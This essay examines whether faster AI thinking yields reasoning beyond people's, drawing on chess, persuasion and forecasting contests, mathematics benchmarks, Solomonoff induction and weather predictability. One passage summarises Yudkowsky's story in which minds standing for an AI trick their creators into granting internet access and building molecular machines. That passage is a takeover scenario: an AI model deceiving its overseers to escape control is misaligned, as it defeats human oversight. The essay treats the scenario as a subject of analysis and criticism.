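Smaller models mostly rearrange their training text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained one on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a model with 110 million parameters, trained only on astronomy with the Earth at the centre, sometimes produced remarks about the Earth moving but could not build an argument from them. A model that small struggles to sustain any explanation for several sentences, so its failure is weak evidence of a barrier to reasoning beyond the training text.

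*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. The test used three historical episodes, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's older theory of the aether, and two invented ones, with twelve trials of each.

| Episode | Real names shown | Names disguised |
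|---|---|---|
| Relativity against the aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals against ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy against grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model did no better than chance overall when the names were disguised, although it still got relativity right every time, probably because the formula identifies the episode. The overall result suggests that the model was remembering who won rather than judging the theories. But it also did well on the invented episodes, which it can't have read about, when it could see their names. Meaningful names must therefore have helped it reason as well as remember.

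### Adding limits and removing them

If a limit helps a machine learn, a developer can impose it. Mita and colleagues did this when they restricted a model's memory and then relaxed the restriction. Other developers could limit a model's training data or how much information two networks can exchange. People can't do the reverse and give a child a perfect memory for a year. So even if limits are good for learning, a machine can benefit from them during training without having to keep them afterwards.

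Genewein and colleagues point out that a strong inductive bias speeds up learning by ruling out possibilities, but if the right answer is among those, extra computing power won't bring it back. A bias that suits a short life on the savannah may be a poor guide to quantum physics. Some machines will have human-like limits in any case. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which has little power, can exchange little data with Earth, and has to act before instructions could arrive.

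A machine without such limits would still need to understand them to help people. In his talk, Griffiths imagines a superintelligence trying to infer what people want from their actions. If it assumed they could compute as much as it can, it might conclude from their failure to cure cancer that they didn't want a cure.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that an abstraction barrier might stop individual systems without stopping a large group of them. This depends on what the barrier is. If models can't form new concepts at all, every copy has the same limit and adding more won't help. If each copy forms one only rarely, more copies help a great deal, although someone would still have to test the new concepts against the physical world. Human science seems to work in this second way, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test.

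## What contests between people and AI systems show

Hassabis's test is hard to run fairly, but people have competed against machines for decades. A machine may win because it works faster than its opponent, remembers more, or judges each situation better, and the score doesn't show which. The most useful contests are those in which someone took one of these advantages away.

### Chess and StarCraft

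IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly because of its speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov could consider perhaps two or three, so he must have been far better at choosing which ones to consider.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In 2018, David Silver and colleagues reported that it had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, by 155 wins to 6 in a thousand games, with the rest drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of its thinking time, so its advantage did not come from examining more positions.

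AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays those moves out several turns ahead. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes human expertise in much the same way. Experts rely on stored patterns, as strong chess players do, and simulate unfamiliar situations in their heads. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant didn't know there was a fire in the basement, but the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and water had little effect on the flames.

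AlphaZero's better judgement took a lot of computation. Its four specialised chips could do up to about 370 trillion simple operations a second, or 6 billion for each position. Stockfish's 44 processor cores had only about 1,600 clock cycles per position. AlphaZero had also played 44 million training games in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Speed therefore helps explain AlphaZero's success, but mostly speed in training rather than during play. Since 2020, Stockfish has also used a small neural network while still searching very quickly, and it is stronger than before.

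Quick hands help in the strategy game StarCraft II because players command dozens of units at once and can see only part of the map. An early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games against two professionals in matches announced in January 2019, but it could see everything visible to its side without moving a camera. It then lost a live game to one of them when it had to move a camera as people do. For the final version, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues kept the camera and allowed at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. The cap removed only part of its physical advantage, because it could act only as often as a fast player but never missed a click. Much of its remaining advantage was probably good strategy, learned from human games and then from far more practice than any person could get.

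### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero evaluates positions better than people do, it may use ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

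They treated a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play from each position, along with worse lines that it rejected. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a worse one, then v has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

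The pattern must be at least as strong at every step of the line AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists meet this condition, so the researchers took one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They looked for an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test the rest for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each concept more accurately than patterns from human games, and dropped the 27.1 per cent of these that failed.

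Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
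| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although players this strong already look for them.

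In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on the same square, but first used it to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. That pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Players know each element of this plan but rarely combine them, because they learn early not to give up a queen for so little.

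AlphaZero's ideas also overlap a great deal with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be read from the network's activity, although it was trained without human games. In one late layer, Schut and colleagues found 8,269 independent directions of activity for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. A difference this small isn't a sign that AlphaZero thinks about chess in an alien way, though the directions aren't individual ideas.

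The grandmasters learned at least some of the new ideas from a handful of examples, so people can understand those ideas. This doesn't fully settle whether AlphaZero's ability differs in kind, because the test for a difference in kind allows people help only from other people, and the grandmasters had AlphaZero's solutions. Chess players had centuries to find such plans without AlphaZero and mostly didn't. The experiment also can't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that people could never learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn quickly.

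### A prediction that people would keep up

Chess may be a poor guide to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that biology does not set the limit on what people can do. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have tools and accumulated knowledge. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between a machine and trained people with good equipment. This argument resembles Deutsch's case for universality but concerns what people manage in practice.

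The argument is strongest when the person still contributes something. A grandmaster who copies Stockfish's moves from a laptop plays superb chess but contributes nothing to the choice of moves.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to outclass people at relatively few real tasks, even when people don't have AI of equal strength, because in many others people are already close to the *irreducible error*, the error that remains however well anyone thinks. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a blog post that disagrees with much of their outlook, quotes the prediction at length and calls it a great test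 case.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI systems against skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a neutral chat on another subject.

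Ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems raised it by about 13 points on average.

Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7 afterwards, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

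The researchers also made the AI write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long as a debater did before sending them. The table compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
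| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI's lead over them had apparently come from how much it could write in the time available. At ordinary reading speeds, a 294-word message takes one to one and a half minutes, so people talking to the unrestricted AI spent most of the conversation reading arguments. People talking to a debater read each message in 10 to 20 seconds, then waited a minute and a half.

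Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and whether the claims were true mattered little. But the coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI with only about five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent. So the debaters must have compensated for making fewer claims in some other way.

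The tie with the slowed AI is also less reassuring for people than it looks. The debaters had prepared for about sixteen hours in total, while the AI drew on what it had learned in training, and slowing its replies didn't reduce its memory. On the other hand, the researchers banned copying and pasting and didn't let people type while waiting for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs could have sent much longer messages. The experiment didn't test this sort of simple tool, which is the sort Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

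In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. These were real donations, but giving up to £1 to a well-known charity is hardly acting against one's own interests, so the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. It does make it hard to defend the broader idea that human persuaders are close to the upper limit of persuasiveness, at least in text conversations between strangers.

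Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Forecasting

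Forecasting shows more clearly what irreducible error means. A common way to mark a forecast is to take the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) and square it, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Skill can reduce only the second part. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22, which is only slightly worse.

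Luck can easily hide such a small difference. If both forecasters answer fifty independent questions of this kind, the worse one will finish ahead about 22 per cent of the time. The better one needs more than 200 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of winning. So even if AI systems became noticeably better than people at judging probabilities, a short tournament might not show it.

The true chance also depends on what the forecaster knows. A coin about to be tossed has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but someone who could measure the toss precisely enough could do better. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, because small measurement errors grow over time and looking further ahead can take exponentially more data, but he points out that people may not be close to those limits. He cites a survey of professions in which weather forecasters, who get quick and clear feedback,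 perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since intelligence analysts are among the people who forecast geopolitical events for a living. But the best amateur forecasters, who are the opponents that matter here, do practise with feedback.

By August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best AI forecasters and the best human forecasters performed too similarly to say which were better. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. Partway through the summer cup, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's system had dropped to fortieth. Forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI system a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup and gave a 95 per cent chance that one would win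 a cup before 2030.

A rough extrapolation put the best AI systems at about 31 on a scale where top professional forecasters score 36. The systems had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up in about six months if the trend continued. The extrapolation adds nine months of progress to account for software that guides a model through its research, and people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that nine months may be too little.

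The clearest advantage of AI systems so far is speed. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7 per cent chance and cited 212 sources, taking five minutes and costing $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of top human forecasters for such a question could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

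Speed can also look like better judgement. One founder said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need hours for each market. Even if the founder's claim is accurate, it doesn't show that the AI's individual forecasts were better than an expert's. He doubted he could repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

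Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting had held, but only narrowly, and it was much too early to know whether AI would level off near the best human forecasters or surpass them. In a tournament restricted to finance, Preseen's system had already beaten every human entrant.

### Mathematics and its cost

No such ceiling is visible in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest, which can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only one left that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and changed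 the set between the two tests. But corrections alone can't explain a rise this large.

These problems have known answers, so solving them isn't discovery. Genewein and colleagues mention several results from 2026 that go further, including a proof about when the equations for a fluid pushed by an outside force break down, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

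Genewein and colleagues say that results like these require a great deal of money and computing, but they don't give a cost for each. They estimate that the cost of the computing needed for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At a fourfold annual drop, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that expensive results may not stay rare for long.

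Readers can learn little about an AI system's efficiency from a list of solved problems unless they also know about the failures. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which make a natural test for AI. Suppose a company spends $100 on each of 500 open problems and solves five. Each solution cost $10,000, even though each successful run cost only $100, because the company couldn't know in advance which five would work. Readers can calculate the cost per solution if every problem gets a fixed budget, but not if the company publishes only its successes.

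Many attempts, like many copies of a mind, help only if someone can recognise the right one. A reliable checker can automatically pick a correct proof out of 3,000 attempts. If it wrongly accepts even 1 per cent of bad proofs, it will also pass about 30 false ones, and a mathematician will have to read them all. Mathematics suits AI so well partly because a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy for a machine to check, so speed can make up for poor judgement about what to try.

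A model that succeeds in mathematics doesn't necessarily have better ideas than a mathematician. It might have tried thousands of ordinary ideas, or remembered an obscure method from another field. But brute force alone fails in mathematics, as it does in most realistic problems, so the model must be good at guessing which steps are promising.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Speed and stored knowledge help much less when a task is new and extra attempts lower the score. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. Players score higher if they need few actions compared with people, so a system gains little by trying every option.

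When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up, which uses the same supporting software for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

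The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, but the gap between the scores is more useful for working out what limited Astra. The same model produced both scores, so it must already have been able to work out the rules of most of the games. In the standard set-up, it apparently lacked a good way to keep track of what it had seen and tried. The limit therefore looks like one of memory rather than judgement, and better software for handling context removed nearly all of it.

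People need no special software to remember what happened a few moves ago, so the standard score is still a fair measure of the model alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tools applies here too. A model with a good system for taking notes should still count as a model, just as a person with a notebook counts as a person. A score that rises from almost nothing to well over half in six months is poor evidence that people have a permanent advantage in learning from few trials. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence.

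### Open-ended research

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal for the player to discover, whereas researchers also have to decide which results are worth having. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents couldn't simply recall the answers.

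The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge harshly when someone else takes on their question. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the pattern fits the results in mathematics. An agent can quickly test whether its code runs, but no program can test whether an experiment answers an important question or whether the evidence is convincing. A faster agent could produce a hundred papers instead of one, but someone would still have to choose among them.

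## Why faster thinking still needs observations and experiments

A program can test a chess move or a line of code in a fraction of a second, so a faster mind can soon find out whether its ideas work. A biologist testing whether a drug slows ageing in mice may have to wait two years. How much speed helps the biologist depends on how much a mind can work out from the data it already has. Sotala similarly rephrases the question of how far machines could surpass people as how much better machines could become at using small amounts of sense data to learn which actions serve their goals.

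### Gravity from three frames

Yudkowsky thinks machines could become enormously better at this than people are. He made the case in a short story, "That Alien Message", which first appeared on 22 May 2008, according to the repost *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*. In the story, the stars over a world of very clever people start to flicker, one bit per second, and the bits form a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third. The people use the pictures to work out the physics of the senders' universe, and eventually discover that the senders think far more slowly than they do. They talk the senders into giving them internet access and trick someone into mixing proteins that build tiny machines. To the senders, all of this takes three days. The people stand for an AI system and the senders for us.

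In the story's best-known claim, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would already be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's mechanics. It would need the third frame to see that the apple is speeding up, because two frames show only how far the apple has moved. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second.

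Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people use evidence very inefficiently. One yes-or-no bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, but forty bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a trillion, and a webcam delivers millions of bits a second. But even the thinkers in his story have to wait for data. A whole planet of them studies the first two pictures for ten years, and they still have to make a major change to their theory when the third arrives, because it is the first to show how speeds change.

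### How few mistakes a perfect learner makes

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that uses all of its evidence. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. The learner predicts the next bit by a weighted vote, then drops every program that got it wrong.

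Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates everything the learner will ever see. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start. Each time the vote is wrong, the learner drops at least half of the remaining weight. But the total can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the correct program has that weight and is never dropped. The learner can therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long it watches. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* similarly puts the number of errors in a deterministic world at around the length of the shortest program that generates it.

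A more general version allows for chance. Let M be the probability the learner gives to the next bit being 1, and μ the true probability. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, then

expected total of (M − μ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K.

For a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total squared error is at most about 347. A learner whose probabilities were always wrong by 0.1 would add 0.01 to that total with each bit and reach the maximum after about 35,000 bits, which is a small fraction of a second of video. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this theorem as the main justification for using Solomonoff's method on long sequences with a simple source.

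The theorem is correct, but it implies much less about webcams than it seems to. No computer can carry out the method, because the halting problem is undecidable and so no algorithm can identify every program that will never produce another bit. Even an approximation needs a way to avoid trying programs one at a time, since there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits.

The 1,000 bits describe only the law. A program that predicts what a webcam will show must also describe the room, the light and the marks on the apple. If that takes ten million bits, the maximum total error rises from 347 to about 3.5 million.

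The theorem also limits a learner's errors, not the number of observations it needs. A learner could watch an apple on a table for a year, predict every frame correctly, and learn nothing about how apples fall. If two theories predict the same frames, the learner can't use those frames to work out which is right, so it may not know what would happen in an experiment that nobody has done.

### Many laws fit a falling apple

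titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, wrote a detailed reply to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. He separates inventing an equation from having grounds to believe it. A learner that goes through every short program will reach general relativity eventually, but this is no use unless the data favour it over the others.

titotal argues that most of the data in a picture is repetitive or irrelevant, in reply to a possible defense of Yudkowsky that general relativity might fit into a kilobyte of code while a single picture contains megabytes. For example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains hardly more information than one from a toy camera. Similarly, once a few frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the next thousand add very little.

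Constant acceleration is also compatible with many laws. The video would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the floor pulled on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the frame about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. Even a learner that guessed this could not tell how the object's pull weakens with distance, because gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

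The learner could look for the pull between two apples instead. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, gravity accelerates them towards each other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect his argument.) In ten seconds, each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. To detect such a weak pull, Henry Cavendish used very heavy balls and a delicate balance, and shut out wind and vibration, which titotal points out nobody does by accident.

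General relativity is even harder to detect. The early evidence for it was a drift of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, and the slight bending of starlight passing close to the sun. At the end, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. A mind that confidently inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

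titotal seems right about three frames. His argument has less force against a system that has read the scientific literature, since it starts with the results of centuries of experiments, and he accepts that no real AI would be as deprived as the one in the example. He also thinks an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experimental results.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler spent years working out the orbit of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations. A faster mind with the same records might have needed only an afternoon. But Kepler rejected his best circular-orbit theory because it disagreed with Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Earlier observations were often wrong by more than that, so a faster mind with only the older data would have had no good reason to give up the circle.

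### How far ahead anyone can forecast

A mind that knows the right laws still needs to know the present state of whatever it wants to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in that knowledge grow exponentially. If they double every τ days, a forecast stays useful for about

τ × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error) days.

According to RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, every halving of the starting error adds one doubling time of useful forecast. Thinking faster doesn't reduce the starting error. If the error doubles every 1.5 days, measurements ten times as accurate add 1.5 × log₂ 10, or about five days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate add only about fifteen.

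By this formula, better instruments would always let a forecaster see further ahead. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, suggested that the real atmosphere is harder to predict because it contains swirls of every size, and errors grow faster in small swirls than in large ones. Once an error has spoiled the forecast of the small swirls, it spreads to bigger ones. In his model, each size of swirl has a limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, however small the starting error. The result assumes that small motions contain enough of the energy.

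Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains a limit on forecasting using a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller swirls, but errors in those swirls might double twice as fast. Suppose a forecast reaches seven days ahead, the first halving adds 3.5 days, and each later halving adds half as much as the one before. The range grows to 10.5 days, then 12.25, but never passes 14, however small the boxes get.

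*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. The paper also cites later research suggesting that a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

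### A thirty-day forecast in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They compared GraphCast's forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved each forecast, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods.

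The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a subset of 61 forecasts run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records. This looks like evidence that much better measurements could double the range of forecasts.

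But Vonich and Hakim had to know the next 14 days of weather to find each set of changes, or the next 32 days for the subset of 61. A forecaster could apply the average of all the changes without knowing the future weather, but that reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

The changes to the starting conditions may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than corrected errors in the data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather can use only some of the adjusted data. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the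 forecasts improved about as much. A better forecast therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the data or the model.

They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. A change that helps two very different models is more likely to be a true correction to the data.

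*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the thirty-day result. It found that AI weather models mostly lack the rapid error growth from small swirls that Lorenz described, and attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather patterns without the errors they would introduce.

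One test compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, the growth of errors was much closer to what physicists expect, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. In another test, a model trained to run backwards could reconstruct the previous six and a half days of weather. This should be practically impossible, because small errors grow rapidly when a physical simulation of the atmosphere runs in reverse. The models evidently learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

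Vonich and Hakim instead suggest that small swirls may have little effect on large patterns, because their forecasts matched the real weather after they adjusted the starting conditions. This is possible, but their own follow-up shows that such adjustments can hide a model's faults. The thirty-day result is therefore weak evidence that better instruments would be enough to forecast the weather that far in advance.

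Hassanzadeh and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust confident claims about how much data a task needs. One earlier estimate put the records needed to forecast weather from past data alone at about 10³⁰ years, but AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to similar events in another.

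### When experiments set the pace

In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence is enough to solve problems. He argued that a superintelligence couldn't cure ageing just by reading every paper on it and thinking. Someone would have to test ideas on cells and bodies, which change at their own speed. He also argued that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider.

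Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a longer list of limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals take time to grow. Some fields, such as particle physics, have too little data to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, people impose rules such as those for clinical trials, and physical laws make some things impossible. Genewein and colleagues call a similar problem the embodied bottleneck, and they regard the size of such obstacles as an open research question. They note that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve.

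Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors, also limits the gain from faster thinking. Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project, and the rest takes as long as before. The table shows the result for three kinds of project.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
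| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a project's time, making the thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only 9.9 times as fast. A ten-year project would take about a year, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments. *If Anyone Builds It* treats it as physically possible for a mind to run 10,000 times as fast as a person's. Such a mind would experience a one-week cell culture as a wait of about 190 years.

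A tenfold speed-up would still be extremely important. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that human groups have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. A country whose research ran ten times as fast as its rival's would gain a fifty-year lead in under six years. Amdahl's law is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do a century of biology in a week, but not a reason to think people could keep up with it.

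### Fewer experiments, or more at once

In the table, a faster thinker does the same experiments as a slower one. If the faster thinker could work out how to do only half as many, the project in the middle row would become nearly 20 times as fast instead of 9.9. Making thought another thousand times as fast, while still doing all the experiments, would increase the project's speed by less than 1 per cent. So extra thinking is often best used to decide which experiments to skip.

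Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, and each test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 days on average. A cleverer experimenter can find the infected sample in one day by giving every sample a different ten-digit binary number and preparing ten mixtures. The first mixture contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The experimenter tests all ten mixtures on the same day. A positive result means the corresponding digit of the infected sample's number is 1, and a negative result means it is 0.

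This plan reduces the time needed from 500 days to one, as long as exactly one sample is infected and the test can detect the virus after dilution. No amount of intelligence could guarantee the answer with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Greater intelligence also could not make the test take less than a day.

Amodei thinks a lack of ideas has delayed biology more than people realise. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers noticed in the 1980s but didn't turn into a gene-editing tool until about 25 years later. He argues that a small number of such discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that a larger number of capable researchers could make them sooner. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. This roughly matches the tenfold gain in the middle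 row, but he based his estimate on judgement and a few examples, and he runs a company that sells AI.

His example partly weakens his argument, because during those 25 years biologists also needed experiments to learn what CRISPR does in bacteria and how its parts work. Someone who thought about the first observations for a thousand years could not have been sure that the system cuts DNA.

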